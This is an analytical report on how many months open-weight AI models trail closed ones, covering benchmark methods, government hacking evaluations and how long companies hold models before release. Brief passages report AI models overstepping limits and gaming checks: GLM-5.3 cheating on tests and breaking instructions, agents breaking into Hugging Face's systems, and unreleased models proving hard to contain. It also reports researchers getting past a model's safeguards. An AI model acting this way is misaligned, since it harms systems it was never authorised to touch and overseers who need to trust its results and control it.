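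Fixing the suite in advance is a good answer to the charge of picking tests after seeing the scores, but it doesn't show that the suite was balanced. It also doesn't justify the selection of tests in the chart that compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with the government's, because the government's half contains only tests on which V4 Pro lagged. DeepSeek's comparison also did not include the four tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, so a chart using those four instead would have made DeepSeek appear to have understated its model's performance.

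CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, also changed the test suite, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding a second current hacking test. It put GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had scored within about two points of each other on every test they shared except CTF-Archive, where GLM-5.2 led by 39 percent to 32. Matching a model with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 moves it four months along the American timeline, and some of that shift probably comes from the change of tests.

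The margin of error on V4 Pro's 800 is only 28 points, which seems too narrow to allow for a different choice of tests. The statistical method may add further error. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated test results under 18,000 conditions and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked AI models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where there may be only a few dozen models to test, whereas psychologists designed the method for large groups of people. The simulations did not examine the government's own fit, so they give reason for caution about it but do not show that it is mistaken.

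I think the finding that V4 Pro was far behind on these three kinds of task is more reliable than the single estimate of eight months.

### Public and private tests

*How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, provides the most direct evidence on whether private tests give longer lags. It covers nine public and eight private benchmarks, and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

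For each benchmark, the study sets a series of thresholds, usually every five percentage points. The gap at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. DeepSeek-R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview had, so each counts as a 4.3-month gap. The study includes about 110 such gaps in all.

The study dates each gap by the open-weight release that closed it. This backward-looking definition measures how long the gaps closed today had been open. A forward-looking definition would date the same 4.3 months to the release of o1-preview and measure how long a new closed model's lead will last. That may be more interesting, but nobody can measure it yet for recent models. Averaging only the leads that have already ended would leave out the longest ones and make the lag appear to shrink.

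A model that crosses several thresholds at once can close some old gaps and some recent ones. In a reply to a reader, the study's team explained that Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, although the model was less than ten months behind. The method therefore tends to give longer lags than counting back to the first closed model with the same score. This tendency affects both public and private tests, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

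Problems with the testing might explain the difference. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Testers send the ARC puzzles to closed models through the developers' own services, where the questions could leak. Private tests of open-weight models often run on outside companies' machines, and a badly configured machine lowers the score. All three problems would make the lag on private tests look too long. The lag on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad public set of expert questions, may look too short because the open-weight scores came from public or self-reported sources.

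The true difference between public and private tests may therefore be smaller than the near-doubling the study found. But bad hosting can't explain V4 Pro's results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, because CAISI ran the model itself.

The same team made a version of this argument in 2025, in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, using only its own private benchmark, WeirdML. The benchmark has 19 unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code, with five tries in each run. DeepSeek's R1 and its improved version of May 2025 narrowed the gap that o1-preview had opened but did not close it. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly equalled DeepSeek's model, so eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had caught up.

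On Epoch AI's general index, a version of Qwen3 had passed the full o1 that July. Both results could be right if open-weight models had matched o1 on the usual kinds of question but not on strange ones. WeirdML is also one of the eight private benchmarks in the later study, so the two studies are not independent.

### Practice, ceilings and unfamiliar tasks

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark in two ways. They can let the questions into the training data, by accident or on purpose, or build many practice tasks that resemble them. The second is harder to detect and isn't exactly cheating, since practice at fixing software bugs does make a model better at it. Such practice makes the measured lag too short only if the improvement doesn't carry over to other work.

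Tuning to published questions can't explain all of V4 Pro's results. CTF-Archive is public, but V4 Pro did worse on it than on any other test. FrontierScience is also public but does not appear in DeepSeek's comparison, and V4 Pro came within five points of GPT-5.5 on it. The best FrontierScience score was only 79 percent, so the two models were not close because they were near the maximum score. In mathematics, that does explain much of the small gap, since every model in the evaluation scored at least 90 percent.

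Familiarity with the type of task fits the table better. Developers have targeted science questions and software bugs for years, and V4 Pro does well on both. Its worst results are on abstract puzzles, on translating whole programs, and on hacking challenges on which few developers report results. Britain's AISI tested V4 Pro on its own short hacking tasks and found it comparable to a closed model five months older, so the lag depends on the tasks even within one subject.

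In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects something similar of Kimi K3. The model's brittleness suggests to him that tuning for benchmarks has harmed its ability to generalise. He offers this as an impression rather than a measurement, and he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

Lambert (2026) takes a milder view in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. He presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. He finds their models less robust in use. In long sessions, for instance, he has to clear an agent's working memory and start again more often. Open-weight models are very far behind on a few unusual tests, including WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but he says they do unexpectedly well on countless others. He concludes that they are not a fundamentally different class of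 model, and that it would be naive to attribute their position to overfitting alone.

Closed models can also do better on tests than in use. Lambert says Google's Gemini 3 had outstanding benchmark results, but few people were using it for agent work. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the closed ones in real performance than Lambert does. Both consider the benchmarks imperfect, so more scores from the same tests may not settle their disagreement.

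### What to ask about a quoted lag

Anyone who reads that a model is "two months behind" or "eight months behind" can check a few things before relying on the number:

- Which closed model is it being compared with, and on which tasks? Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.
- Did the evaluator choose the tests before seeing the results, and could the developer have practised on them?
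- How close are the best scores to 100 percent? If they are very close, a tie means little.
- How many tests is the figure based on? The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) derived K3's overall hacking score from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and warned that its margin of error was wider than other models' for that reason.
- What instructions and software did the model have? GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, a difference large enough to change which closed model it appears to match.

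## Is the lag longer for hacking, long tasks and visual reasoning?

In 2026, open-weight models were about four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with two to six months on general indices. These ranges overlap, and models measured on both don't consistently lag further on hacking. The lag looks longer for long simulated attacks and visual reasoning, at roughly seven months each, but the figure for attacks comes from two open-weight models and the figure for visual reasoning comes from one test. Hacking has by far the most evidence, mainly because governments test for it.

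### Short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks

For its July 2026 study, AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each of which it considered a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

It first gave them 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. AISI grades these by the experience a person would need: 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight suit experts. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

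GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. However, the expert level has only eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack without help. The study focuses on one range, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in hacking. V4 Pro's lag on this range was therefore at least seven months, which the study's headline of "4 to 7 months" slightly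 understates.

AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It has far fewer ranges than tasks, and it can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacks the skill for one step or can't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so one obstacle could account for much of the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month one. But AISI got broadly similar results on its other ranges, which makes that explanation less likely.

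In earlier internal tests, AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lags of four and five months on short tasks are clearly shorter, but the seven-month lag on the long attack falls within that range.

All these comparisons give each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. $85 would pay for about 70 runs with V4 Pro, which would help if it sometimes succeeded but not if it always stalled at the same point. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, and it thinks its figures slightly understate their capabilities.

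### Kimi K3 and the difference between once and reliably

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The first model to do this was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). AISI reported that result in April, so the first full success by an open-weight model came three to four months later. But the two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten runs, and no open-weight model had come near that. With only ten runs, K3's single success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1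 percent to about 45 percent.

The joint assessment gives no lag in months, but its results on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit, suggest a rough minimum of 95 days. K3 scored 32 percent, while GPT-5.5, released 95 days before K3's weights, had scored 40.7 percent in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2. The two evaluations are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in one and 24 percent in the other, but that difference is small next to K3's shortfall. K3 achieved the test's most severe outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20.

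In December, AISI reported that two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Both solved it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI has yet to publish an open-weight result on this range, so the lag there is still unknown.

### Rival estimates for GLM-5.3

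Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5, a closed model released in June. Taken alone, that result would suggest a very short lag.

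Anthropic also considers the model close to the frontier of a few months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, because both can build complete exploits without human help. If the two models are equally capable, the lag was less than five months when the weights came out.

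Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it had restricted Mythos Preview partly because it expected other developers to catch up. A finding that they have caught up, with weaker safeguards, supports that decision and the case against releasing the weights of such models. But Anthropic's commercial interest is mixed, since a company that sells closed models gains little by telling customers that a free one is nearly as good.

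Testers without that interest confirm some of this. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's assessment of September 17, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In October the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading models did better. Neither finding shows that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

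In separate tests, Irregular also found the model breaking its instructions, which *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as cheating. This is a reason for some caution about any score that counts right answers without checking how the model got them.

Epoch AI's hacking index gives the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview, which scores 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Two newer closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171. Barry estimates from these scores that open-weight models are six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

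The figure of six to seven months counts back from October, about eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. GPT-5.5 was about four months old when the weights came out, so GLM-5.3's lag at release was close to the four months that AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. The higher October figure therefore doesn't show that the hacking lag grew over the summer.

### Are these models worse at hacking than at other things?

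A hacking lag is long or short only in comparison with the same model's general lag. Three open-weight models of 2026 have estimates of both:

| Open-weight model | General lag | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) to 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months on short tasks, at least 7 on a long attack (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) to 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (CAISI, and AISI on short tasks), nearly 7 on a long attack (AISI) |
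| Kimi K3 | 95 days (Raschka) | at least 95 days on one test |

The hacking lag is within the range of general estimates for short tasks, and reaches or exceeds the top of that range only for long attacks.

Most of these pairs combine different evaluators and methods. The exception is CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, which used one method for both figures and found that the model was stronger at hacking. Its hacking performance was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The hacking estimate uses four benchmarks, including two older ones that CAISI keeps for historical comparison.

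Epoch AI's figures, by contrast, weakly suggest that the lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for hacking, compared with a general lag of four months in early 2026. But the general lag rises to six months if near misses don't count, and it is an average over five months of data, while the hacking figure describes one model at one time. Given these caveats and the CAISI result, there is no good reason to think that hacking as such has a longer lag.

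A developer can also change the lag in a subject by choosing what to train for, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the open-model newsletter Interconnects, says the model is probably narrower than its closed rivals. It adds that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. If so, the lag in a subject partly reflects how much the developers who are behind care about it, and a long lag may shrink quickly once they start to care.

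### Skills that closed developers restrict

Closed developers limit what the public can do with their models in hacking and some areas of biology, which complicates the definition of the lag. In CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, evaluators tested the leading US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to find out what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the results compare open-weight models with abilities that most customers of the closed models cannot fully use.

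Refusals hardly matter for ordinary programming, but for some hacking requests they may already make an open-weight model more useful to the public than a stronger closed one. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits. A member of the public could therefore get help from it that a stronger closed model would block. This makes the lag in publicly available hacking help shorter than the lag in the models' hacking ability.

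There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. The finding covers one open-weight model and gives no exact figure, but it doesn't suggest that restricting a skill makes it take longer to match. A restriction controls who can use a company's model and doesn't stop rivals from training the same skill into their own.

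### Long tasks outside hacking

If long attacks are harder for open-weight models because of their length, these models should also lag further behind on other long tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* fitted trends to METR's data and put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, which is similar to their general lag.

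A lag of this kind can still mean a large difference in what the models can do, because task length has been growing exponentially. If the frontier doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind can manage tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a figure chosen here only as an illustration, an open-weight model 4.4 months behind a closed one could complete tasks a little under half as long. A developer could then find that the open-weight model fails at a full day's work that the closed model finishes.

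Tests on realistic work suggest a larger difference between open-weight and closed models than the METR trend does. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools, with one attempt at each and no human help. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those, according to Mantell and Stewart. The test doesn't measure the lag in months, and 11 tasks from one employer are a narrow sample.

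CAISI's PortBench also tests long work, because it requires rewriting a whole program. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent in CAISI's evaluation, and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent in CAISI's earlier evaluation of V4 Pro, so GLM-5.2's lag on this test was more than four months. On SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks involve fixing one bug, GLM-5.2 was less than six points behind GPT-5.5. Task length could explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but so could practice, since SWE-bench is public and familiar and PortBench is private.

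### Pictures and advanced mathematics

Open-weight models are about seven months behind in visual reasoning, according to Epoch AI's furniture assembly test. This lag is longer than most general estimates, but it comes from one test of one kind of visual problem. Kimi K2.5 closed a ten-month gap on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which offers some support for a longer lag, although the method behind that figure tends to give long lags. Developers have probably also trained their models less on tasks like these, which may explain the longer lags just as well as anything specific to vision.

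In mathematics, the school-competition problems that CAISI uses are too easy to reveal a lag. On one set, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview, 97.8 percent to 95 percent. On the harder Apex problems, V4 Pro scored far below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released two months earlier, so V4 Pro was at least two months behind in difficult mathematics. The full lag depends on when a closed model first reached V4 Pro's score, but DeepSeek's comparison includes no older models that could show when that was.

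## How long do companies hold a capability before the public can use it?

Published estimates of the open-weight lag count from the day a closed model reaches the public. By then its developer has already had it for some time, a period called here the internal lead. In the three cases below whose start and end are known at least roughly, the internal lead lasted between three and a half and seven months, about as long as many recent estimates of the open-weight lag. Three cases are very few, and outsiders know the dates only because the companies published them.

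### Cases with dates

A blank in this table means the event hasn't happened or its date isn't publicly known. "First internal evidence" is the earliest dated sign that the model existed.

| Case | First internal evidence | Announcement | Restricted release | Public release | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | | March 14, 2023 | July 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
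| o3 | | December 20, 2024 | | April 16, 2025 | January 27, 2026 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Gold-level mathematics models | | July 19 and 21, 2025 | August 1, 2025 (Google) | | November 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (as Fable 5, with hacking blocked) | late August 2026 (GLM-5.3, hacking only, disputed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | by August 10, 2026 | | | September 3, 2026 (strongest hacking skills limited) | |
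| Anthropic's "Model 2" | by August 14, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | | | |
| Claude "research" version | | November 2026 | | | |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it about seven months later. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives the gap as six months, so even this well-known case has no agreed starting point. An open-weight model first outscored GPT-4 about 23 months after training ended, but the open-weight lag counts only the 16 months after GPT-4's release.

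OpenAI had o3 by the day it announced the model, but how long it had o3 before then is unknown. By the dates in Epoch AI's table, the public release came 117 days after the announcement, and Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score 403 days after the announcement. Counting from the announcement assumes that the version announced in December was as capable as the one released in April. It may not have been, because companies often keep changing a model between a demonstration and a release.

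In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. On August 1, Google gave its gold-level model to a small group of mathematicians, while paying subscribers got a faster version that had reached only bronze level in Google's own tests. In November, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which it said had also solved five of the six problems, though by then the problems had been public for four months. Neither OpenAI nor Google had announced a general release of its gold-level model at that point. A study that measures the open-weight lag from public release would therefore have no start date for this skill and would leave it out.

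### Mythos Preview from February to August

Anthropic has published more dates for Claude Mythos Preview than are available for any other recent model. Its *System Card* (2026) says that the model showed signs of unusual ability during training. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review, its first such review, before letting employees use the model widely. It wanted to be sure that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Staff got access to an early version on February 24, 2026.

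On April 7 Anthropic announced the model and said it would not be generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. According to a footnote, the company's safety policy did not require it to restrict the release.

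The public got a model of this class on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic released a new model in two forms with identical weights, Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects. When one is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, but is close to Mythos 5 on most other work.

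The internal lead ended in June for most of the model's capabilities, but not for hacking, the skill that had caused the delay.

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days.

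General ability and hacking need separate sums:

| Stage | General ability | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| From staff to partners | 42 days | 42 days |
| From partners to the public | 63 days | no public release |
| To an open-weight model | at most 148 days from public release | about 143 days from partner access |
| Total | at most 253 days | about 185 days |

The hacking column ends with the release of GLM-5.3's weights around August 28, although whether that model equals Mythos Preview is disputed. It is a weaker candidate in other subjects. KrASIA, a technology news site, reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on a test of difficult software projects, and cautions that this does not make it the stronger model overall.

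The general column ends with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4. In Raschka's comparison, the first closed model to reach its score was Fable 5.1, from September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have scored higher than Fable 5, from June. Another open-weight model may have passed Fable 5 sooner, so 148 days is a maximum.

The general column follows a simple rule:

total delay = internal lead + open-weight lag

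The internal lead was 105 days (42 + 63), so a lag counted from public release would leave out at least two-fifths of the total.

The rule also means that a company can shorten the measured open-weight lag by releasing later. If Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to the public in February, and open-weight developers had still caught up on the same date in November, the lag would have been 253 days rather than 148. Rivals might have caught up faster after an earlier release, since they could have studied the model or trained on its outputs. Part of any fall in the measured lag may therefore come from closed developers holding their models longer before release.

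Open-weight developers hold models back too. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before it published the weights, so if the model does match Mythos Preview, Z.ai reached that level at most about 171 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. That figure measures the gap between the two companies, while the wait for a model the public could download would be 185 days.

### When did Anthropic first have the ability?

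The internal lead may be longer than the 105 days counted from February 24. Anthropic saw signs of the model's strength earlier, during training, but gives no date for them.

Other evidence suggests a shorter lead, at least for hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and the much stronger one that partners received in April. If the February version resembled the weaker one, Anthropic did not yet have the full ability on February 24 and acquired it within the next six weeks.

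The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23. If Anthropic's staff had that version on February 24, the public got a model of about the same level 58 days later, though with OpenAI's safeguards. A competitor's release can end a company's internal lead without any decision by that company.

In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the April version is about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. A straight line through hacking scores since early 2025 would have reached the model's score about seven months later. This figure measures how far the model jumped, not the internal lead, and would be the same if Anthropic had released the model on the day training ended.

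### Why companies wait

Companies most often give safety testing as the reason for the delay. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which annoys users but leaves a margin for error. Anthropic therefore spent some of the time between April and June building protection that didn't exist when the model was finished.

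A restriction on one skill allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra after a delay, much as with Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) connects the delay to a series of incidents, including one in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its rules called for extra caution, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Further work did not resolve the concern. On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. The public release followed two days later.

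OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting restriction with Z.ai's two weeks of testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners. Z.ai could not restrict access permanently because it planned to publish the model's weights, so it could only choose when to release them.

Companies may also lack the computers to serve everyone. Anthropic sold Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Even so, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for use until it had enough capacity. This suggests that capacity was short after the release. It is unknown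 whether the shortage also delayed the release, although a cheaper model is easier to offer to millions of people.

A company also gains by keeping a strong model to itself. Its engineers can use the model to build the next one, and rivals can't train on outputs they never see. Fable 5's classifiers block attempts at distillation and some requests for help in developing frontier AI. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. Blocking them also protects its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

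The US government also began to delay releases in June 2026. An executive order on June 2 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can offer their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to the German broadcaster DW. A company that uses the full 30 days adds a month to the wait before even the restricted release. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports.

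The suspension of Fable 5 does not make a good case for this kind of control. It began after Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in question. If so, the government spent almost three weeks blocking a capability that people could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

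Both companies nevertheless want the government to formalize its review process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). A fixed review period would at least let a developer plan a release date.

### Why they hurry

When Fable 5 became unavailable on June 12, automated work stopped mid-task, and some customers switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. A company that never releases a model also loses customers to rivals, though less visibly, because people who want that level of ability buy it from whoever sells it first.

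Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and needed to show investors fast growth while assuring governments that their models were safe.

Fear of rivals also appears in accounts from inside the companies. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said companies keep building despite the danger because of commercial pressure and because they fear that "less responsible" competitors will get there first. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that executives worry about losing the lead if they show restraint.

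These are mostly reasons to build quickly, though, and a company can build quickly while releasing slowly, which widens the gap between its internal and public models. If its progress doubles in speed and it still holds each model for three months, its internal models will lead its public ones by twice as many points as before.

### Models that stayed inside in late 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), drawing on the company's risk report, says that staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely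 trains and never means to sell.

Some unreleased models are experiments, not finished products that the company is holding back. The company may use what it learns from them in a later model that it does release. The public would then get the capability without ever getting the original model, and no one outside the company could say when the internal lead had begun.

Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models. A company in that position would struggle to tell when a new ability first appeared.

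By November the gap between unreleased and public models seemed to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some staff thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

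The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no scores or training dates for these models. But some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped with solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. I think these results are good evidence that the internal models are much more capable than the public ones. They are much weaker evidence of how long the lead is, because with progress this fast, models only a few months old could be far ahead of the public ones.

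In these cases, the results became public, but the companies kept the capability that produced them to themselves. Anyone can use a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a mathematician outside the company who wants the same help with another problem has to wait until the company releases the capability or a rival matches it.

Employees at both companies have discussed making this arrangement permanent by reserving the strongest models for internal use. Mills reports that the companies could still sell what those models produce, through products for business, science and mathematics. The companies could then hold a capability indefinitely, and the public could use it only if others matched it.

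Anthropic replied to Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model's attack on Hugging Face in 2026 supports this. Holding a model back keeps criminals from using it but does not limit what the model might do on the company's own computers. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

### Cases that nobody outside can date

Dates are available only for disclosed cases, which probably exaggerate how long companies usually hold a capability before releasing it. Mythos Preview and Astra are well documented largely because the companies delayed them and explained why. An ordinary model that went from final tests to public release in three weeks would not get the same attention.

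But the average includes only leads that have ended. It leaves out Model 2, which has no release date, and any model the company has never mentioned. If most of the longest leads are missing for these reasons, the dated cases understate how long companies hold their strongest models. The two errors work in opposite directions, and outsiders can't tell which is larger.

The same uncertainty applies to the developers who are catching up. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months in June 2026. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, answered in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese companies may well have very good models that they keep private. If they hold models back for as long as American companies do, the two delays cancel out and the published lag is roughly the gap between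 the companies, though it still understates how long the public waits.

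## What lets open-weight developers catch up, and what keeps them behind?

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The leading closed developers can afford far more of it than most companies that publish weights. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5 and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2.5, about one-eleventh as many. It rates the first figure as speculative and the second as likely. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored less than two points below it on the ECI.

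### What the difference in compute predicts

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, because developers find better training methods and better data. Suppose it falls by a factor of g each year, and a follower has k times less compute than the leader used. After t years, the level costs 1/g^t of what it cost the leader. The follower can afford it once g^t = k, so

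lag = ln k / ln g years

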